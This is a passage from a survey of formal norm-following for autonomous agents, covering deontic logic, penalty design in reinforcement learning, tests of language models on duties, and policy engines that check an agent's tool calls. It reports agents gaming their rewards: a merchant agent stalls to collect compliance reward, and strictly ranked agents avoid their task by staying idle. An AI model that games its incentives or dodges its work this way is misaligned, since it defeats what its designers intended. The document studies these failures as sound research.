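| 0 | 8 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 1 to 4 | it is out, with the cycle off |
| 2 | 8 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 3 to 6 | it is out with the cycle off, or in with it on |
| 5 | 8 to 9 | 10 to 12 | 6 to 9 | it is in, with the cycle on |

With a bonus of 2, the range for staying out overlaps the range for entering while the cycle is on, so both actions are best and the robot no longer has a duty to stay out. With a bonus of 5, it ought to enter. The program has made no error in either case, because the model contains only the values and not R1, which is still in the hospital's rule book.

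The highway controller behaved in the same way. In a second version of the model, a collision happened only if the car refused to yield and another car drove aggressively. When yielding had a high enough value, the car had a duty to avoid a collision in the next step. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the values so that refusing to yield was also a best action, that duty disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively.

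Shea-Blymyer and Abbas regard this as the purpose of the method. Another of their papers, *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), argues that a designer who chooses a utility function implicitly builds in ethical and social values, and that these must be made explicit. Few people would see that a bonus of 5 cancels R1, but a ward sister can immediately reject "The robot ought to enter the isolation room."

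This defense is convincing as long as somebody checks the right rule. R3 passes with all three bonuses because the bonus applies equally to both ways of entering, so a hospital that checked only R3 would notice nothing. The hospital should check every rule, and it needs a rule book written independently of the values.

The method also hides conflicts. When the isolation room requests medicine, R1 and R5 require opposite things, but a single set of best actions can't guarantee both "in" and "out". So either the assigned values determine which duty holds, or neither does. Shea-Blymyer lists the inability to express real dilemmas as one of the logic's flaws. The searches for rule conflicts described earlier are still necessary before anyone assigns values.

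### Learned policies and their repair

When engineers model the setting in which an agent learns by trial and error, they usually give each possible outcome of an action a probability. Expected Act Utilitarianism, the logic in the 2022 paper, uses these probabilities to compare actions by their average value. With a bonus of 2 and equal chances of the better and worse outcomes, staying out is worth 8.5 and entering with the cycle on is worth 8, so the robot again has a duty to stay out, although the ranges overlap. But if entering goes well 80% of the time, it is worth 8.6, and the robot has a duty to enter instead. With this method, the hospital has to trust the probabilities as well as the values.

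The algorithm for the highway controller establishes only that the car has a duty, given the values, not that the car meets it. An agent that always chose a best action would meet all its duties, but a learned policy may not. Suppose that with a bonus of 2 and equal chances, the robot's policy enters with the cycle on in 30% of cases because it hasn't learned to distinguish 8 from 8.5. A second check, of the policy itself, would show that it breaks R1.

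A program can repair the policy by searching for the one with the highest average value among those that meet the duty. Here, that policy is to always stay out, which raises the average from 8.35 to 8.5. With a bonus of 5, the robot has no duty to stay out under the assigned values, so the hospital would have to impose R1 as a constraint. The robot would then lose 2.5 per visit, the difference between 11 for entering and 8.5 for staying out. This loss measures how strongly the designers' values conflict with the rule, and they may prefer to correct the bonus. Designers can also change the policy by training the robot with penalties.

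### Agents with an explicit order of principles

Designers can rank principles instead of using numerical values. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) consider systems that sometimes have to decide whether to obey a rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their system, Ethan, which is a rational agent, a program whose beliefs, goals and intentions appear explicitly in its code. For normal operation, the design assumes that testing or verification has already made Ethan's behavior acceptable. In exceptional circumstances, a separate planner proposes plans, and Ethan ranks them by the ethical principles they violate.

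Suppose the hospital ranks carrying an infection out of the isolation room as worst, entering without an order as next worst, and a late delivery as least bad. The planner proposes entering with the cycle on, entering with it off, and waiting outside while a nurse comes. Waiting violates only the lowest-ranked principle, the one against late delivery, so the robot waits. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to verify that if Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle, all the other plans were worse. This property can be checked even when every plan violates some principle, whereas a simple check for violations would then reject whatever the robot did.

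The model checker covers all runs of the agent's actual program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes this method, program model checking, from ordinary model checking, which covers all runs of a model. Checking the program itself removes the risk that the engineers' model differs from the code. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the check takes place before operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

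The number of cases still limits the method. If each of three plans can violate any combination of three principles, there are 512 cases to check, and with five plans and five principles there are more than 33 million. The verification also covers only the component that chooses between plans. If the planner wrongly labels a plan as violating nothing, Ethan will choose it, and the verified property will still hold.

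The formulas can refer to the agent's beliefs, for example by stating that it will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot that mistakes the isolation room for room 12 could satisfy such a formula while breaking R1. Checking the whole robot would also require verifying its sensors and any learned components. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes fully formal verification as unlikely to be realistic for complete, complex systems.

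### Rules that a planner can use

A hospital can also give the planner the rules and have it look for a plan that breaks as few as possible. Claßen and Delgrande do this in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, using a logic that AI researchers have long used to describe how actions change the world. They write rules such as "if the agent is committed to entering, it ought to enter with the cycle on". A procedure then ranks actions by how far they depart from the rules. For R1 and R3 alone, it gives rank 0 to any action other than entering, 1 to entering with the cycle on and 2 to entering with it off. These ranks match the order of the three actions at the door without anyone having to choose the values.

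Claßen and Delgrande compile these ranks into the planner's description of the world. A counter starts at 0 and each action adds its rank, so an ordinary planner can minimize the counter without reasoning about norms. They prove that, under certain conditions, the counter always equals the total rank that the rules assign to the plan. These conditions hold, for example, if the rules don't mention facts that change over time. R5 depends on whether a room has requested medicine, so it falls outside this simple case. Rules about order in time can refer only to the action immediately before or after, so they can't express a ten-minute deadline. Their worked examples have two or three rules each.

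Adding ranks also creates comparisons that the rules don't contain. Two unauthorized entries with the cycle on count as equally bad as one with it off, and three count as worse, which a hospital worried about infection would be unlikely to accept. Exceptions also cause problems. In one of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, people ought not to eat with their hands, but ought to when eating pizza. The ranking then implies that people ought not to eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that this may be undesirable and trace it to a method designed for reasoning about what is normal. For the robot, "leave the cycle off when entering a room" and "run it when entering the isolation room" would together count against entering the isolation room, even on a doctor's order.

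Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use the same family of logics to track duties as they begin and end. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it, and locking it creates a duty to notify a manager. They state a theorem that such an action creates a duty that persists until it is fulfilled. The highway logic couldn't guarantee this persistence for R5. Ending a duty once it is fulfilled suits achievement obligations, but a duty to stay out of the isolation room would end as soon as the robot was out.

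Their rule for ending a duty also seems too strong, because it creates the opposite duty. As in SDL, they count something as obligatory if it is true in every acceptable alternative to the present situation. When an agent fulfills a duty, their axiom keeps only alternatives in which the content of that duty is false, so the opposite becomes obligatory. If a robot entered the isolation room and started the disinfection cycle, it would at once be obligatory for the cycle to be off.

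## Training a learning agent to follow norms

A planner needs a description of how each action changes the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error without such a description. It observes its state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects its estimates as it acts. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots and vehicles, but an agent trained only on reward will break a rule whenever doing so increases its total reward.

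A group at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, has worked since 2021 on getting learning agents to follow formal norms. Most of its methods fix a fault the group found in an earlier method.

### A theorem prover that filters actions

In 2021 Emery Neufeld and three colleagues attached a "normative supervisor" to an already trained agent. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes how it works. In every state, the supervisor translates the facts and norms into a theory in defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor keeps the actions that conflict with the fewest rules.

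The agent learned its policy without the norms, so it can't plan around them. Suppose a self-driving car has chosen a route along a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops it at the entrance, and the car has to turn around. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must now break some rule, although it could have obeyed them all by taking a different route.

In 2022 Neufeld measured this loss in a small version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat ghosts for extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and under further definitions, eating a ghost counted as eating a person, which is not benevolent.

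| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewards only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| rewards only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| rewards and punishments | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| rewards and punishments | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts, but the agent then won fewer than half its games.

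### Punishments assigned by the prover

To fix this, Neufeld used the prover during training, so that the agent received a punishment whenever it took a forbidden action (lower half of the table). In one version, the agent considered only the actions with the least expected punishment and picked the most rewarding of these. It never added punishments to rewards, so the size of a punishment made no difference. Trained this way, the agent ate a sixth as many ghosts as before and won more games. With the supervisor also running during play, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man ran into a ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

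This method fails on contrary-to-duty obligations such as R3 for the same reason that Anderson's single violation mark does. A hypothetical robot that has broken R1 gets the same punishment whether or not it runs the disinfection cycle, so it skips the cycle to save effort.

Neufeld demonstrated the failure with a game in which a merchant crosses a map, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. The norms forbid the merchant to enter dangerous areas and require it to negotiate by unloading its goods if bandits attack it in one. The merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area on the test map. It fought the bandits and kept its goods because fighting and unloading carried the same punishment.

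The remedy was to have the agent choose, among the actions with the least expected punishment, one that breaks the fewest norms at that moment. Fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the merchant unloaded. On another map it entered a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because the way around led through two others. Minimizing violations over a whole trip can therefore mean breaking a norm that the agent could have kept. A hospital might not accept a robot that enters the isolation room at noon to avoid two entries in the afternoon, since R1 doesn't provide for such a trade.

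Running the prover at every step is also slow. Neufeld used it to compute the number of violations in advance for every relevant combination of facts and actions. This took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99%. But the method evaluates each step separately and cannot express a deadline, so it cannot train a robot to follow R5.

### Penalties for violation specifications

Temporal logic can express deadlines, and it had already been used to train agents. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. It gives an agent an extra reward whenever its run so far satisfies a temporal formula. Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2024 that using a formula that describes compliance with a norm, which is the natural choice for a designer, can teach the agent to stall.

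In one example, a rule forbids the merchant to cut wood. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it brings to market, and the bolt adds *r* points for every step without a violation. A reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay. Obeying the rule is worth more than cutting the wood only if *r* is above 103. But the merchant can stand in a dangerous area and keep failing to escape. It then collects *r* for 15 steps instead of the 10 that the trip takes, and loses only 50 points when the game ends. The trip is worth more than stalling only if *r* is below 60, so no value of *r* meets both conditions.

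Their normative restraining bolt instead penalizes the agent whenever its run satisfies a violation specification. A run without violations therefore earns no extra reward, however long it lasts. For R5 and a request from room 12, the mechanism works as follows.

1. The automaton for the violation specification has three states: *idle*, *pending* and *violated*.
2. A request moves the automaton from *idle* to *pending*, and a delivery moves it back. If the ten minutes run out while it is in *pending*, it moves to *violated*.
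3. The automaton's state becomes part of the robot's own state. "In the corridor with a request pending" is now a different state from "in the corridor with no request pending", and the robot can learn a different action for each.
4. Reaching *violated* costs the robot a penalty, and the automaton resets to *idle*.

Without the third step, the robot couldn't learn R5 reliably, because Q-learning bases its estimates on the present state and not on what happened earlier. But adding this automaton doubles the earlier model of the robot from 36 states to 72, and ten automata of the same size would bring the total to almost 37,000.

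Without the reset, the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area after entering the first. The researchers set the penalties by hand, at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading during an attack. The merchant trained with these penalties and the reset unloaded in the first area and avoided the second.

A permission adds a reward that cancels a penalty. For R4, the robot would receive the penalty for entering, plus a reward of equal size if a doctor's order was in force.

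### How large the robot's penalties must be

Suppose a request for medicine comes from the isolation room and no doctor has given an order. The robot gains 10 points for a delivery and loses 2 for disinfecting. The penalties are *a* for entering, *b* for a missed delivery and *c* for not disinfecting. If each penalty applies at most once and later points count in full, the robot has these sensible options:

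| What the robot does | Points from the task | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | 0 | b | −b |
| enters, delivers, disinfects | 10 − 2 | a | 8 − a |
| enters, delivers, doesn't disinfect | 10 | a + c | 10 − a − c |

Once the robot has entered, disinfecting is better if 8 − a is greater than 10 − a − c, so *c* must exceed 2. Staying out is then the best option if −b is greater than 8 − a, so *a* must exceed b + 8. With b = 5, *a* must be above 13. If the hospital chooses a = 12 and c = 3, the robot enters and disinfects itself, because its total is then −4, compared with −5 for staying out.

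A mistake in one penalty can undo another rule. With *a* = 13.5, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *a* is above 13, but the robot still enters, because entering and leaving the cycle off gives it −4.5, compared with −5 for staying out. The penalties needed also depend on the reward for the task. If someone later raises the reward for a delivery to 20 because the robot is slow, *a* must exceed *b* + 18, and the old value no longer keeps the robot out.

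Now suppose the hospital wants R5 to take priority over R1. With *c* above 2, the robot enters if *b* exceeds *a* − 8. If *a* is 10, then *b* = 3 is enough. The more important norm can have the smaller penalty because the 10 points for delivering already favor R5.

### Computed penalties and the 2025 guarantee

Working out penalties by hand is practical for three options but not for thousands of states. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered bolts, which only require the designer to rank the norms. A program then computes the penalties, treating each norm as a separate objective. It first finds every policy that would be best under some choice of penalties, then picks the one that fits the ranking. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a sum under constraints, to find the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.

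In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route passed through at least one. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these penalties, the merchant crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time and avoided another, even though it would have found more resources there. As with the robot, the higher-priority norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns points by reaching the market. Someone reading the training file therefore can't tell from the penalties which norm matters more.

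Keeping the norms separate also lets the designer suspend one after training by setting its penalty to zero. The program may then have to repeat the last step of the calculation, but not the search through policies, which takes a lot of computation.

The 2025 theorem guarantees that a policy that is optimal under the computed penalties minimizes the expected, discounted number of violations of the top-ranked norm from every state. Among the policies that achieve this minimum, it also minimizes the same quantity for the second norm, and so on down the list. Each part of the theorem limits what a hospital could conclude from it.

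The theorem covers optimal policies, and training may stop before the agent has found one. The merchant trained for 5,000 or 10,000 games, depending on the test. "Expected" means an average over chance events, so even an optimal policy can sometimes break the top norm, and the minimum need not be zero. "Discounted" means that later violations count for less. If each step reduces a violation's weight by 10%, eight violations twenty steps from now weigh slightly less than one violation now. For a game with a single starting point, the program compares policies only from there, so its penalties guarantee the ranking for runs that begin there. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do its job.

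The calculation takes too much time and memory for large problems. In the worst case, the program has to store as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. For a robot with 72 states and three actions, that is more than 10^34 policies. Finding the two penalties for the merchant's sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, and Pac-Man has far more states than the merchant's map.

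### Strict priority under risk

Even with unlimited memory, a strict ranking could produce a useless agent. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, the car minimizes expected collisions by never leaving, however small the risk on the road.

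This had already happened when Neufeld moved the 2022 method to a larger maze with two ghosts. The version with strict priority stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. Another version, which weighed punishments against points, ate about 0.03 ghosts per game and won 92% of its games.

The invented robot would behave the same way. Suppose that on one in every thousand trips to room 12, a porter pushes the robot into the isolation room. If R1 strictly outranks R5, the robot stays on its charger. In terms of penalties, a trip is worth about 10 − *a*/1000 and staying on the charger is worth −*b*. With *b* = 5, the robot stays on its charger only if *a* is above 15,000, which is what a strict ranking amounts to. At the door of the isolation room, any value above 13 was enough to keep it out. A value between 13 and 15,000 therefore gives the hospital what it presumably wants,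 a robot that makes its rounds but doesn't enter the isolation room of its own accord.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues therefore gave up both the exact calculation and the strict ranking. They replaced the table of estimates with neural networks, which can handle many more states, and searched for good penalties by trial and error. They used two standard learning algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

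The maze had 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man earned 10 points per food pellet, 200 per ghost and 500 for winning, and lost one point per step. For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 choices of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies for each choice and played 1,000 games with every policy.

They then scored each choice by combining the points won in the game with the share of possible violations that the agent avoided. Each step up in priority multiplied a norm's weight by ten. A large improvement on a lower-ranked norm could therefore outweigh a tiny loss on a higher-ranked one, which a strict ranking never allows. In a test with two ranked norms, raising the multiplier improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse.

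The final results are averages over 20 newly trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games. In the table, "late" means Pac-Man reached 100 points without eating a ghost.

| Norms | Violations per game, DQN | Violations per game, PPO | Games won, DQN | Games won, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 3.71 ghosts eaten, 0.65 late | 3.64 ghosts eaten, 0.73 late | 84% | 85% |
| eat no ghosts | 0.009 | 0.005 | 93% | 89% |
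| eat no ghosts except the blue one | 0.053 | 0.024 | 90% | 88% |
| eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | 0.12 | 0.06 | 82% | 83% |
| eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | 0.09 eaten, 0.41 late | 1.03 eaten, 0.04 late | 18% | 82% |
| the same, and pause for a turn after eating one | 0.86 eaten, 0.12 late, 0 missed pauses | 1.10 eaten, 0.03 late, 0.003 missed pauses | 77% | 90% |

Under the simple prohibition, violations fell from more than 3.5 per game to fewer than one per hundred games, and Pac-Man won more often than without norms. With DQN, his average score fell from about 1,490 to 869, mainly because he gave up the points for eating ghosts. Two rival methods that plan with answer set programming had averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game.

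In the fifth row the norms conflict, and the duty to eat a ghost has priority. The best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost per game, and PPO came close to this. DQN broke the higher-ranked norm in about 41% of its games and won only 18%. It also ate few ghosts, which implies that in about half its games Pac-Man broke neither norm. That is possible only if he never reached 100 points, either because a ghost caught him early or because he stopped collecting pellets. An agent can avoid a deadline that depends on its score by scoring too few points. The robot in R5 can't do this, because its deadline is set by a clock.

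The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the researchers used PPO to search for the penalties in this row and then reused them for DQN. When they added the pause and ran a separate search for new penalties, DQN won 77% of its games. The pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, the kind of norm on which the theorem prover's punishments had failed. Here both algorithms learned it almost perfectly, while the baseline agents missed more than three pauses per game.

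These agents received a list of prepared facts, such as the positions of the ghosts. When the researchers trained DQN on images of the screen instead, it learned the simple prohibition, but training failed on every set of norms that combined the duty to eat a ghost with a ban on eating ghosts. The penalty for being late comes long after Pac-Man should have eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent couldn't connect the penalty to that failure while it was also being penalized for eating ghosts.

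The 2025 guarantee doesn't cover penalties found by search, so no theorem shows that they are the best ones or that the trained agent breaks the top norm as rarely as possible. The hospital would have to rely on measured violation rates, which hold only for conditions like those in the test. The choice of penalties also depends on the scoring formula, so someone has to decide how much a lower-ranked norm may count against a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues tried the search on the merchant's map, where exact penalties were available. The search found different penalties but led to the same policy, which is encouraging but doesn't show how good the penalties for Pac-Man are.

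The search also takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps, which the harder sets of norms required, took about five hours on one processor core. At that rate, trying 100 choices and training five policies for each would take about 2,500 core-hours, although the work can run in parallel.

### Wrong labels and unforeseen cases

All versions of the bolt need a correct labelling function. Even the agents that learned from images received the state of each automaton separately, so they didn't have to recognize from the picture that Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A hospital robot would have to get its labels from sensors. If its software mistakes the isolation room for room 12 during training, the robot receives no penalty for entering, so it learns that entering is fine. The opposite error would penalize it for visiting room 12, and it might stop delivering there.

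The norms may also fail to cover a case in which breaking them is right. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, adds a bolt that treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. R1 presumably exists to protect patients from infection. If a patient in the isolation room stops breathing and the robot is carrying the nearest dose of adrenaline, concern for patients may justify going in, although none of the five rules permits it. To train a robot this way, the hospital would have to write down its values as well as its rules, and decide how much weight to give each value. A checker that uses R1's violation specification would still record the entry, so the staff could later review whether they agree with the robot's decision.

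## Applying formal norms to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a database search, an email client or a command line, and reads each result before choosing the next call. Unlike the Pac-Man agents, it can read rules in English, so a company can put its rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to work out what they require. The company can also place a separate program between the model and its tools to check every proposed call against formal rules and block any call that breaks them. The model then doesn't have to reason well about norms, but something has to translate each call into the terms of the rules.

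### Inferences about duties

The simplest tests require a model to judge whether one sentence about duties follows from another. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) turned 11 such inference patterns into 640 problems. They compared these with similar problems about knowledge, in which "it is certain that" replaces "it is obligatory that", and added arguments with two premises. Of the five models they tested, all from 2024, GPT-4o scored highest on the problems about duties.

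| GPT-4o's accuracy | No examples | With examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise, duties | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| One premise, knowledge | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Two premises, duties | 78% | 92% | 86% |
| Two premises, knowledge | 63% | 84% | 77% |

The prompts with examples contained a solved problem for each pattern, so the 97% may reflect pattern matching more than reasoning, as Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge.

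Most of the models did badly at inferring "may" from "must", a step that SDL's axiom D allows. Told that people must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the inference that they "can choose to" do so, because it took these words to mean that looking after their health is optional. That is a sensible reading of the English, so the wording of the test partly explains the poor results. The scoring of Ross's paradox is also debatable. The models tended to infer "You must tell the truth or lie" from "You must tell the truth", which was counted as an error although the inference is valid in SDL.

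With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 94% on single-premise problems about duties that fit common sense, but 72% on those that contradicted it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This could matter for R2 of the invented hospital rules, because a ban on disinfection looks odd to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it.

Finding possible violations seems easier, at least for larger models. In Wason's selection task, a reasoner sees four cases with half the facts hidden and picks the ones that could break a rule. For R3, the cases would be "robot in", "robot out", "cycle on" and "cycle off", and the right answer is "robot in" and "cycle off". *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, solved 100% and 98.8% of such problems without examples. Their scores were 30 and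 38.8 percentage points lower when the rule merely described a pattern. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller 2025 model, solved only 17.5% of the problems about duties.

Most evidence on how language models handle exceptions comes from generalizations like "birds fly". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of defeasible reasoning. Several of the strongest models then available did well on many problems, but most models either read "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or confused defeasible conclusions with certain ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11% on average among models that scored above 75% without it. A model that read R1 as having no exceptions would overlook the doctor's order in R4.

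None of these tests isolates contrary-to-duty obligations, so a model's score doesn't show whether the model would infer that a robot must still obey R3 after breaking R1.

### Applying whole rule books

Real rules are longer than one sentence. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, collected 6,232 tasks about US taxes, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task contains the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as how much tax Alice owes. A model can answer directly, or translate the rules and facts into a program in the logic language Prolog, which then computes the answer. The researchers also selected a harder subset. They tested eight general-purpose models, all from 2025, on it, with these best results:

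| Task | Hard cases | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the tax owed | 35 | 44.4% | o3, program |
| Decide whether a claim about tax follows | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct |
| Compute baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% | o3, program with examples |
| Predict an immigration appeal | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct |
| Answer a question on housing law | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, program with examples |

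The scores without a percent sign are macro-F1, which gives both possible answers equal weight. The scores are imprecise because there are so few cases. For example, the 95% interval for o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%. The tasks are "deontic" only in a broad sense. Computing a baggage fee requires a model to apply rules, but the case need not involve a violation. The main results don't separate cases with exceptions from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether exceptions make cases harder.

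A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the rules in a file that the model could search with command-line tools. With the better of two general-purpose tool setups, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax computations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. The score of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from 2026, fell from 34% to 11%. Attempts that crashed or ran over ten minutes counted as wrong, which may explain part of the fall. Both GPT models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so higher settings and newer models may well do better. Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 21% in the first paper and 30% in the second, so small differences on these 35 cases mean little.

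### The effect of "must" and "ought"

A model may also classify a sentence as expressing a duty when it doesn't. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no real duty, then had models label each sentence as deontic or not. GPT-4o labeled 2% of the sentences deontic without these words and 98% with them. Across the models, all from 2024, "must" had the strongest effect (86% labeled deontic) and "have to" the weakest (64%). People show the effect too, but less strongly. Their average rating of how clearly a sentence expresses an obligation, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

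Some of this comes from the wording of the question, since "You must take an umbrella" is arguably deontic grammatically, even if nobody has a duty to take one. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether a sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without "must", though other models still answered yes. Prompts with solved examples and a request for reasons reduced the average rate of "yes" answers from 88% to 28%.

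The words also made little difference when the models judged, in 110 stories, whether someone unable to fulfill an obligation still had to comply. The bias therefore seems most serious for an agent that has to find its own duties in text that mixes rules with other statements. For example, a staff handbook might say that the robot must stay out of the isolation room and also that everyone must try the new soup, where the second "must" is only a recommendation.

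An agent can reason well about norms and still violate them, so researchers can measure its conduct separately. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work with a simulated company's customer records. In sixteen runs of 165 tasks with prohibitions, the agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts and violated at least one in the other 232. Most failures on these tasks came from leaving out required work, and an agent that did nothing would have passed every check for violations.

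### A policy engine between the model and its tools

An external checker can stop a forbidden call whether or not the model understands the rule. Companies already use such checkers for access control, to limit who may open or change what. Two common languages for writing these rules are Rego and Cedar. Given a user, an action and a resource, their engines typically return "allow" or "deny".

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough for agents, because permitting an action often creates a duty. Its prototype, AgenticRei, uses the policy language Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that release an agent from an obligation. When two rules conflict, a priority rule determines which prevails, as the superiority relation does in defeasible logic. The engine denies any action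 that no rule permits.

An invented company could give its agent these rules:

- **E1.** Do not export customer data.
- **E2.** If the compliance office has signed a waiver, you may export customer data.
- **E3.** After an export under E2, notify the data protection officer within 24 hours.
- **E4.** If the officer requested the export herself, you need not notify her.

E2 prevails over E1, as R4 does over R1, and E4 prevails over E3. The "waiver" in E2 is a permission, while E4 is a dispensation. Joshi and colleagues sometimes blur this difference. In their example of a payments agent, they describe an approval for large payments as a dispensation in the text but encode it as a permission in the policy.

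Suppose the agent wants to send the file *customers_q3* to an auditor and has a waiver. AgenticRei's design would handle the call as follows.

1. The model proposes a call to the export tool. The agent software checks that the call has the right format.
2. An extractor intercepts the call and reduces it to three items: who is acting, the action and the resource. It discards any waiver from an issuer that the policy doesn't trust.
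3. The engine looks up the file's class. An ontology, a formal list of classes and their subclasses, states that *customers_q3* is customer data, so E1 applies.
4. The waiver makes E2 applicable, and E2 prevails. The engine returns "permit" with E3 attached.
5. An obligation manager records the duty and its deadline.
6. The tool exports the file. The software adds the duty to the result, and the model reads both.
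7. The model should now call the notification tool. If the deadline passes without a notification, the manager alerts somebody.

The outcome depends on the waiver and on who requested the export.

| Waiver | Requested by the officer | Verdict | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes or no | deny | none |
| signed by the sales manager | yes or no | deny | none |
| signed by the compliance office | no | permit | within 24 hours |
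| signed by the compliance office | yes | permit | none |

The notification in step 7 is itself a tool call, and the engine denies every call that no rule permits. E1 to E4 require the notification but don't permit it, so unless the engine treats required actions as permitted, it will block the notification. A published example, in which an agent must report software installations to a security officer, also has no rule permitting the report. Before using such a policy, the company should test whether the agent can perform every duty it might acquire.

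The payments example has a similar gap. It permits only payments with special approval, so by itself it would block every small payment too. Its 15-day deadline for a report appears only in a comment, so a program can't enforce it unless somebody enters it elsewhere. Such mistakes are easy to make, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no tool for checking a policy before use.

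The published evaluation measures speed but not how often the verdicts are right. On one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the logical query, which is fast enough to check every call. The prototype compares only the name of a waiver's issuer and doesn't verify a signature, so it couldn't detect a forged waiver.

### Comparison with other rule languages

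Joshi and colleagues call their export example "inexpressible" in simpler engines. This seems too strong as a claim about verdicts, because Cedar could produce the same verdicts as those in the table. In Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the encoder would have to write the exception into E1, as in "do not export customer data unless the compliance office has signed a waiver". The company would then lose the separate priority rule, which makes later exceptions easier to add and lets an auditor see why E2 prevailed.

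Some duties don't need a richer formal language. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states five obligations in a temporal logic that can refer to earlier events, but on its recorded test data, the current tool call alone was enough to decide whether each obligation was met.

E3 is harder, because no verdict on the export can make the agent send a notification afterwards. An encoder could add a rule that blocks the next export until the officer has been notified of the last one. This gives an agent that exports data every day a reason to notify the officer, but it has no effect on an agent that exports once and stops.

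Languages that describe whole sequences of calls have the same difficulty if they check calls one at a time. *Sapien* (2026) permits a call if the calls so far could still be extended into an allowed sequence. A company could use it to allow only the notification after an export, but if the agent stopped after exporting, the program would have no call to block and the notification would not be sent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) keeps a graph of earlier messages, calls and results, which helps trace where data came from, but it too works by releasing or blocking proposed actions.

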